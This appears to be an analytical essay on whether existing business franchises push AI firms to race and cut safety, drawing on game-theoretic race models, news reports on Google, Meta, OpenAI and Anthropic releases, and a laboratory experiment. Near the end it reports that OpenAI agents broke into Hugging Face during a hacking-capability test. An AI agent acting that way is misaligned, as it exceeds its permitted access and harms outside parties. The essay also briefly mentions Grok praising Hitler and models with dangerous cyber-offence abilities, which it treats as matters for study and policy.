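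By 2025 Google had become less willing to publish its research. That April the Financial Times, citing interviews with current and former DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had introduced a tougher review of papers and a six-month delay for "strategic" ones about generative AI. One researcher said he couldn't imagine Google now publishing its 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

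When a firm withholds a method, rivals are less likely to launch a competing product soon. This lowers p in the earlier worked example, so the firm has less reason to hurry its own launch. Publication limits may therefore defend Search by slowing other companies, and could slow the whole field if other laboratories do the same.

DeepMind's limits on publishing research harm safety. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind had blocked a paper that would have made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. Researchers often need published papers to advance their careers, so the limits also give them a reason to leave. Google said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

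### A model released before its safety document

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers and within days to everyone. It published the model card on 16 April, about three weeks later.

A model card is a short document that describes what a model does, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and several colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the idea in 2019. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the model's input and output types and describes its architecture.

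The publication date matters because a model card is most useful before people rely on the model. A hospital choosing a model can compare test results, and outside experts can notice that a test is missing. Once millions of people are using it, the company can respond to a bad result only by fixing or withdrawing the model, and both are harder than delaying the release. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on important new models when it released them.

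Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety before release and had put out an experimental version to get feedback. The model card's late publication therefore doesn't show that the tests were late. But Google could have written the six-page card fairly quickly once the tests were done, so it evidently didn't treat publication as a condition of release. Outside experts called the card sparse, and the first version didn't mention Google's framework for severe risks. The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in the summer.

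Google published more about safety, and did so sooner, when it released Gemini 3 that November. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google published its assessment of severe risks alongside the launch and gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access. Competition had become fiercer in the eight months since the earlier release, and Google put Gemini 3 into AI Mode on launch day, the first time it had brought a new Gemini model to Search so quickly. Public criticism of the earlier release may have contributed to the better safety reporting.

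### Who gets the chips?

Google can use one of its AI chips to train a model, answer questions in Search or serve a cloud customer. When chips are scarce, training is the easiest to postpone, because search users will wait a second or two at most and cloud customers have contracts, while researchers can wait longer. Researchers will therefore tend to lose chips to Search and cloud customers unless somebody senior reserves some for them.

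Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says he sets the pace. According to 9to5Google (2026), he told investors in July 2026 that Google's first priority was to allocate what it needed to "compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", which he called the foundation for everything else. He also said the next generation of models would need to be much larger and that Google was already training Gemini 4.

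The cost of that choice is easy to underestimate. Suppose Google could rent out a chip for $2 an hour. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 240 million chip-hours, so Google would give up $480 million of rent. That is less than 2% of its latest quarterly cloud revenue, but a laboratory runs many experiments besides the final training run. Google could avoid the choice by building more data centres, and it is doing so. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Alphabet's spending on infrastructure for its own models and its customers' had just turned its cash flow negative for the first time.

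In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described a different order of priority. She told investors that new chips went first to Microsoft's own Copilot products and then to research and development, and the rest went to Azure customers. Azure grew by 39%, and she said it would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters.

Both executives were speaking to investors, who like to hear that a shortage of chips reflects high demand. Dias's account of Google renting out chips while its own coding models didn't have enough also suggests that research doesn't always come first. Still, the two statements fit what the companies have done. Google has kept training frontier models, while Microsoft has concentrated on putting AI into Office and has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

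### How Meta's research group lost its place

Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, in 2013 to found the research group now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). Its scientists chose many of their own subjects and published most of what they found. They also built the first LLaMA model, which Meta announced in February 2023. That month, Zuckerberg set up a separate group to put generative AI into the company's products, and that group took over the later Llama models.

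FAIR's influence declined from then on. Joelle Pineau, who led it, left in the spring of 2025. When Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang that June, LeCun began reporting to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group training its next large models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

LeCun's departure shows that a famous scientist couldn't stop Meta from changing direction, but it had little to do with safety. He thought large language models would never reach human-level intelligence and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works, partly from video. Zuckerberg preferred the method that had produced ChatGPT. Competitors had already shown what it could do, so he might have made the same choice even if Meta had no apps to protect.

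Meta's product executives didn't simply take over from the researchers either. In December 2025 The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Wang, the head of Meta's new laboratory, disagreed with two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth. Cox and Bosworth wanted the laboratory to use data from Instagram and Facebook to train a model that would improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. If the sources were right, the people closest to Meta's existing products wanted the more modest model. Only Zuckerberg could settle the matter, and the general-purpose models that Meta released in 2026 suggest that Wang got much of what he wanted.

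Apple has gone furthest in giving AI to its product organization. Bloomberg reported that in March 2025 Apple moved Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset. Rockwell reports to Craig Federighi, the software chief, as did Apple's next head of AI. The reorganization may have helped Apple ship a better assistant, but it didn't make Apple a frontier developer. That would have required the chips its finance chief had refused to buy.

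### Who can stop a release?

Google, Microsoft and Meta have all published frontier safety frameworks. These policies name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and set out what the company will do if a model comes close to having them. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk until it had reduced that risk. Microsoft, in its framework, gave the final decision to its executive officers or people they appoint.

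The *Progress Report* states that a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Other groups review the products built with those models. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors considers the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, but it only makes recommendations.

The arrangement gives researchers formal power over a model's release but much less over what happens to it afterwards. It also places the forum inside the unit that has to deliver Gemini. That helps because people who work near the model are more likely to understand its faults. But the unit's head is responsible for both speed and safety, and his superior can replace him. In 2023, more senior people launched Bard even though reviewers had recommended against it.

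A written threshold should make this harder. Managers can argue about whether a chatbot is good enough for an experiment, but ignoring a published test result that the company has said requires action is more awkward. The company still chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, though, and if it blocks a model for safety, outsiders may see only another delay. Gemini 3.5 Pro is an example of this ambiguity. InternetUA's *Деміс Гассабіс передає оперативне керівництво Google DeepMind* (2026), summarizing The Guardian, reports that Google postponed the model to improve its coding. That was a judgment about quality, and it delayed Google while its rivals were ahead.

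### What Hassabis says about slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to explain why firms that would all like to slow down may not. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, and further development may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profit is greater than the chance of disaster over the same period.

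Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profit by 8%. If the chance of disaster that year is 5%, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 10%, it prefers to stop only if its rival also stops. The risk depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that stops alone gives up profit and still faces nearly the same risk.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets far out of proportion to the profits. If they find out slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both may continue until there is a disaster. More openness isn't always better in the model, because a firm that can quickly check on its rival may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

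Hassabis's answer fits this model well. He can sincerely prefer a slower pace without slowing Google down, because his condition hasn't been met. His words are therefore weak evidence of how fast Google will train its models, especially since he no longer runs the laboratory day to day. They would matter more in negotiations, where a rival might want to know whether Google would keep an agreement.

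In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone uses it. Holding back a finished AI system can reduce misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't reduce the danger from developing it.

### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Carbon

On 28 October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon but kept it from most of its customers. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the company described the model as its strongest and emphasized its skill at cybersecurity. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that access went first to a group of cyber defenders, who protect computer systems. Google planned to add partners from its Fairwind Program next and to refine the model's safeguards before a wider release.

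Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that organizations in the programme had to pass a background check, log their use of the model and restrict it to their own security teams. More than 650 organizations were partners. Because a model that finds security flaws helps both defenders and criminals, the idea is to give it to defenders first so they can repair some of the flaws before criminals can look for them.

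Google held back Carbon, a model it could have sold, apparently because of what the model could help people do. A firm guided by research judgment should do this. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon ranked first on a widely used index of model capability, with 59 points against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Google's tests, Carbon also behaved better than Argon, the model Google had released two weeks earlier, and made about half as many unsupported claims.

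But the restriction lasted only 13 days. On 10 November, Google announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) that it was opening the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. Thirteen days is enough to find and fix some urgent flaws, especially with a model that can work on them around the clock, but large organizations often take longer than that to install a fix. The quick wider release could mean that the safeguards worked well or that Google was in a hurry to sell its best model, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

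The delay also did little harm to Google's business. Google could still offer Argon, and it was expanding ads in AI Mode to ten more countries that same week. Search could keep growing without Carbon. The case shows that Google would restrict a dangerous model when its main business didn't depend on it. It would be a harder test if a rival's agent were taking shopping queries from Search and Google's only competitive model had failed a safety review.

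### Does product pressure move the frontier or only the rollout?

The effect on rollout is much easier to see. Google had LaMDA for years before ChatGPT's release changed its launch date. By November 2025, Google could put a new model into its main products immediately. Osmani, who worked at Google, wrote in *What's New in Gemini 3.0* that the company shipped Gemini 3 Pro "directly into the products people use every day". AI Overviews alone had 2 billion monthly users by then, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025).

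Competition has also affected training, mostly through budgets and targets. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was aiming for where the frontier would be when Gemini 4 came out. He was setting the size of a training run partly by guessing what rivals would have achieved by then. If he expected them to progress more slowly, he could presumably approve a smaller model or spend longer on it.

However, managers can't order a research result the way they can order a launch. Google merged its laboratories, reserved chips for research and asked for longer hours, but Gemini 3.5 Pro was still late. More chips and people make progress more likely, but nobody knows which experiments will work.

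Protecting old products is also probably not the main reason for the training race. Google could probably answer most search questions with a model some months behind the frontier, and Microsoft plans to use such models for much of Office. In 2026, Google was trying hardest to improve at coding and long tasks, which matter more for selling AI to programmers and cloud customers, a market where Google is trying to catch up. These abilities could become important to Search if agents start doing people's shopping. For now, the threat to Search better explains how quickly Google added AI to its results pages than it does the size of Gemini 4.

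## Does having more to lose make a firm take more safety risks?

A firm with a valuable existing business has reason to take more safety risks if it expects that losing the race would mean losing that business, and fewer if it expects to keep the business whoever wins. Race models in which all competitors share a danger, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, help explain why.

### A race that the winner can ruin

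*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

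In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner of the race and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster leaves all of them with 0. They call e "enmity". For companies, it is the share of the winner's payoff that a firm misses out on if it loses.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, because the AI works only with probability s. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

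se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

Teams choose full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1, where µ is how widely skill varies between teams, e is how much worse losing is than winning, and n is the number of teams. They therefore take more risks when there are more teams or when losing is much worse than winning. They take fewer when skill varies widely, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

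An old business can raise or lower e, depending on whether the losers keep theirs. If a working AI is worth 100 to the winner and 50 to each loser, e is 0.5. With three firms and µ equal to 1, each firm then chooses a safety level of 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If every firm also has an old business worth 100 but only the winner keeps its own, winning is worth 200 and losing is still worth 50. That raises e to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 56%. If all three firms keep their old businesses unless there is a disaster, winning is worth 200 and losing is worth 150. Then e falls to 0.25 and every firm chooses full safety.

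Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about skill makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, openness tends to make the race less dangerous. This is mainly because their firms can slow down when they see a rival doing the same, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once.

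### Secure and threatened franchises

A simpler calculation shows what a franchise does to one firm's choice of speed. Let p be the firm's chance of winning the race and h the chance of a disaster that wipes out every firm's stake. If winning is worth W and losing is worth L, the firm's expected payoff is

(1 − h)(pW + (1 − p)L).

The firm may also have a franchise worth F. If the franchise is threatened and survives only when the firm wins, it adds (1 − h)pF. Going faster raises p and lowers 1 − h, so a threatened franchise gives the firm a reason to speed up whenever p rises by a larger proportion than 1 − h falls. If the franchise is secure, it survives whether or not the firm wins and adds (1 − h)F. Going faster can only reduce that amount, which gives the firm a reason to be cautious.

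Suppose p is 0.40 and h is 0.10, and going one step faster adds 0.05 to p and 0.02 to h. The franchise changes the gain from speed by

threatened: (0.88 × 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.40)F = +0.036F

secure: (0.88 − 0.90)F = −0.02F.

The table applies this to a firm for which winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20. As in the earlier examples, these numbers are invented.

| What the firm already owns | Gain from going one step faster | Largest rise in h it would accept for that step |
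|---|---|---|
| No franchise | 2.5 | 6.4 percentage points |
| Secure franchise worth 200 | −1.5 | 1.4 percentage points |
| Threatened franchise worth 200 | 9.7 | 8.6 percentage points |

The firm whose existing business is threatened would accept about six times as much extra danger as the firm whose equally valuable business is secure. This is the preemption motive again, but here the firm and its rivals also share a danger.

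Most firms would keep part of their franchise if they lost the race. If a firm would keep a fraction k of its franchise F, the franchise changes the gain from speed by (0.036 − 0.056k)F. It therefore favours speed if the firm expects to keep less than about 64% of it. The incumbent in the earlier launch example kept 30 of its 100 when a rival launched, which is well below that threshold. Apple's managers had little sign that chatbots were costing them iPhone sales, so they could reasonably have expected to keep nearly all of their franchise.

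The risks a firm takes depend on what its managers believe about h and k, and they can be wrong about either. An executive who thinks that speed has no effect on the chance of disaster has no reason to be more cautious because the franchise is secure.

The argument also depends on who bears the harm. A scandal that hurts only the firm responsible acts much like h, so a company with a secure franchise should try hard to avoid one. As in the earlier launch example, harm to outsiders affects the firm's decision only if it also hurts the firm, so a company could work hard to prevent embarrassing mistakes while doing very little to prevent damage that nobody traces back to it. The lapses at Google and Microsoft described earlier, such as launching Bard against the reviewers' advice, put users and reputations at risk, so they are poor evidence of how either firm would treat a danger to the whole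 industry.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition adds to a shared danger. It models three labs going through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

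| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the single research share that maximizes the three labs' joint payoff. The resulting pace is very slow, even though that payoff leaves out effects on anyone outside the industry.

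The first row of the table consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also assumed how quickly safety research produces results and how large the prize for winning is. The 69 months and the 6% are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

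In the model, slowing down reduces risk because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay also means more months of exposure to a dangerous system, but under Gan's assumptions the extra knowledge outweighs the added exposure.

Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. At the racing pace, a month's delay lowers it by 0.083. The labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.0075. Gan attributes the remaining 0.075 of the 0.083 to the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance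 of winning.

The contest's importance is partly a product of the method. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until 50% became each lab's best choice, so the contest had to account for whatever the other motives couldn't. The fitted strength isn't absurd, since it gives a lab with a one-year head start 2.5 times a rival's chance of winning, but Gan set it without using data on real AI markets.

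The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk also depends on which motive Gan removes first, because each motive increases the effect of the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is easier to tempt with a prize.

| Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Contest's share of the gap if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

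In the high-risk case, most of the gap comes from the contest on average. In the low-risk case, slightly more of it comes from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others than from the contest. Labs would neglect that danger even if none of them had a franchise to defend or a prize to win.

Gan's model doesn't include existing businesses, but its labs have similar things at stake. Each lab has some value that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe, much like a secure franchise, and competes for a prize that only the winner gets, much like a threatened franchise. In the main version, the prize is three times each lab's secure value. When Gan made the two equal and kept the strength of the contest the same, racing labs spent only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 49%. When the prize was nine times the secure value, they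 spent 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rose to 81%.

The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race, a serious omission for Google or Microsoft. Racing labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers, but this adds nothing to their payoff. A real cloud company gives up sales when it moves chips to research, which should slow it down, but a better model can also bring in more customers, which should speed it up. Gan acknowledges that including this revenue could change how fast the labs go.

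One lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so none of them can reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is high enough, the leading firm can be better off pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind keeps racing until it has caught up, even when the leader holds back.

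Publishing research could also slow the race, according to Gan. If every lab immediately shared its findings on making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This complicates the earlier suggestion that Google's limits on publication might slow the whole field, because secrecy also lets a lab get ahead, and Gan's labs race because they hope to do so. Meta's free models fall far short of the full openness this result requires, because Meta releases finished models and its competitors keep most of their methods secret.

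### Why the White House Accord leaves speed free

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Apple did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord fits on one page and that Trump called it "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

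Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a separate internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will examine the company, and an independent committee of its board will oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, though its text leaves open the possibility that Congress might later make the steps law.

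In Gan's model, labs race because arriving earlier improves their chance of winning. Audits don't change that, but they can reduce the danger if they lead labs to do more safety research. When Gan raised safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power at every lab, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the labs hadn't responded to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the chance was 4% with the same safety effort. Making safety research more productive had a similar effect, with labs offsetting between a quarter and a third of the improvement by going faster.

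A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a very large benefit from a one-page agreement. Whether the accord could achieve anything close to that depends on how companies carry it out, which Gan's model doesn't cover. The model also assumes that an audit never stops work. The accord doesn't require a board to postpone training when an outside evaluator finds a serious fault, but if a board did so until engineers had fixed it, the audit would slow that company down.

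Audits could also help companies hold back together by showing each what the others have built, but the accord doesn't require them to publish the results. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed it but called it only "a start".

### How people behave in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people actually behaved in a simulated race, whereas game theory shows what a calculating firm would do. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

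A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied.

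Playing Unsafe increased a player's risk of losing everything earned in the game, but the risk applied only to players who won or tied. It equaled the fraction of rounds they played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 60% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers had registered two main predictions, and both failed. Participants played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, didn't predict how often they played Unsafe either. Unsafe play does seem to have been more common when the maximum was 10%, but the researchers added that group later, after seeing the first results. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction,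 apparently by mistake.)

The game's rules may explain why the jump from 60% to 90% made so little difference. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, with only a 10% risk of losing them even in the 90% group. A tiny lead was worth so much that a little Unsafe play made sense at every risk level tested. A slight lead in AI is seldom worth that much to a company, since customers can switch when a better model appears.

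Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 for someone who had just played Safe, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. In the model they had registered in advance, however, this effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

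The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. Of the four main regressions that include a player's position, only one found a significant effect, and only barely (p = 0.048). That estimate describes rounds that followed a Safe move by both players. In the estimates for rounds after a player's own Unsafe move, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

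These patterns also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group playing alone. The unsafe option had a higher payoff in every round whatever the other player did, and people may have chosen it for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that each move depends on the whole history of the game, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

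For studying companies, the experiment is useful as a source of questions, such as whether a company loosens its tests soon after a competitor releases something poorly tested, and whether the company that is behind does so more than the leader. Its numbers don't apply to companies. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, while a company has reviewers, lawyers and a board, any of whom may slow a decision or speed it up. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own earnings, so nobody had to weigh harm to others.

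The participants also owned nothing that they could lose by losing the race. A new version of the game could change that by giving everyone 100 points at the start and adding a disaster that wipes out both players' points. In half the pairs, players would keep their starting points unless the disaster happened. In the other half, a player who lost the race would also lose their starting points. If the reasoning about franchises is right, the second group should play Unsafe more often, even though everyone starts with the same amount.

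## Do AI companies with no older business to protect race any less?

AI companies with no older business to protect race too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT early because it expected rivals to launch first, and xAI has released models with little public evidence of safety testing. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back strong models, in some cases for longer than Google held back Gemini 4 Carbon.

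OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are an imperfect comparison group because all three have ties to larger firms. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and pressed it to earn revenue. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought the social network X in March 2025 and has been part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. Still, none of them began with a product like Google Search that a chatbot could replace.

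### Racing with almost nothing to protect

The clearest evidence that these companies race too comes from 2022, when OpenAI had hardly any consumer business. Some of OpenAI's leaders feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023. In mid-November 2022, they told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model, and ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later.

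Anthropic, by contrast, had an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It opened Claude to outside customers on 14 March 2023, a week before Google opened Bard.

Like Google with LaMDA, Anthropic had a working chatbot, kept it internal and released it within four months of ChatGPT's launch. But Anthropic had no search ads, so the replacement effect can't explain why it waited. This makes it more plausible that Google also waited for reasons other than the risk of losing ad clicks. It also makes a launch soon after ChatGPT's weak evidence that a company was protecting an old product.

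xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. The company published no safety report at the launch and released a model card the following month. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late. But xAI was a latecomer with few customers of its own, and it evidently saw no reason to wait until it could show outsiders how it had tested the model.

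### How ChatGPT became a franchise

By 2025 OpenAI had a product of its own to protect, ChatGPT. That January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store. Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually plain admission that a competitor had changed its launch dates.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, who described fewer resources and less thorough work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI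 model safety testing* (2025).

The timing of OpenAI's testing cuts fits the idea that it was protecting an existing product surprisingly well for a company founded in 2015. It cut testing from six months, when it had few customers, to days, when it had hundreds of millions. But by then it also faced more competitors, and it was releasing models more often, so each one may have differed less from a model it had already studied. Automated tests can also save time without making the results worse, and the reports don't show how much of the cut came from better methods.

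The reports also differ on which competitors mattered. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasizes DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models.

Days later OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also made OpenAI's safety standard depend partly on its rivals, because OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

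OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 and three years after Google declared its own code red. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote to staff (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from it that year. OpenAI therefore had a large base of habitual users to protect, though it was still losing money.

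Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He temporarily moved people between teams and set up daily calls. He wanted better speed, reliability and personalization, among other improvements, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, citing the Wall Street Journal. To make room, he postponed work on advertising and autonomous agents.

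Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been counting on several of the postponed projects to help it break even by 2030. So OpenAI put off new revenue to keep the users it already had. Google's code red had covered many products unrelated to Search, so OpenAI, the younger company, focused more narrowly on defending its main product than Google had.

The code red probably affected OpenAI's products and release dates more than its training. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference a week later that OpenAI was trying to improve its models faster and would soon release "a really exciting series of things". GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo, and Altman had already told staff that a new model was coming, so OpenAI must have done most of the training before he declared the code red.

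### Who had the strongest models?

In November 2026, the best AI models, at least by one common measure, came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no older business to protect. If incumbents defending old products were driving the frontier, they should often have the best models. The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

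The leading company changes, though. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model that alarmed Altman, scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its own separate index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a ranking the following month.

These scores show that companies without an older business can set the pace of training, but not that they would do so alone. Anthropic trains partly on Google's chips, and Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early computing. Without that help, both would probably have progressed more slowly. An incumbent's investments can therefore speed up frontier AI development even when its own models are behind.

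### Holding models back

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

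In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at the top of Epoch's index, leading it by one point. Anthropic had therefore spent about two months withholding from ordinary customers a model that might have put it ahead of OpenAI. A restricted release can also impress large customers and save scarce chips, so the delay hurt Anthropic less than it seems. But a company that cared only about winning users is unlikely to have chosen it.

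OpenAI slowed training as well as release. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the need for stronger safeguards to this incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" abilities, the highest level in its framework.

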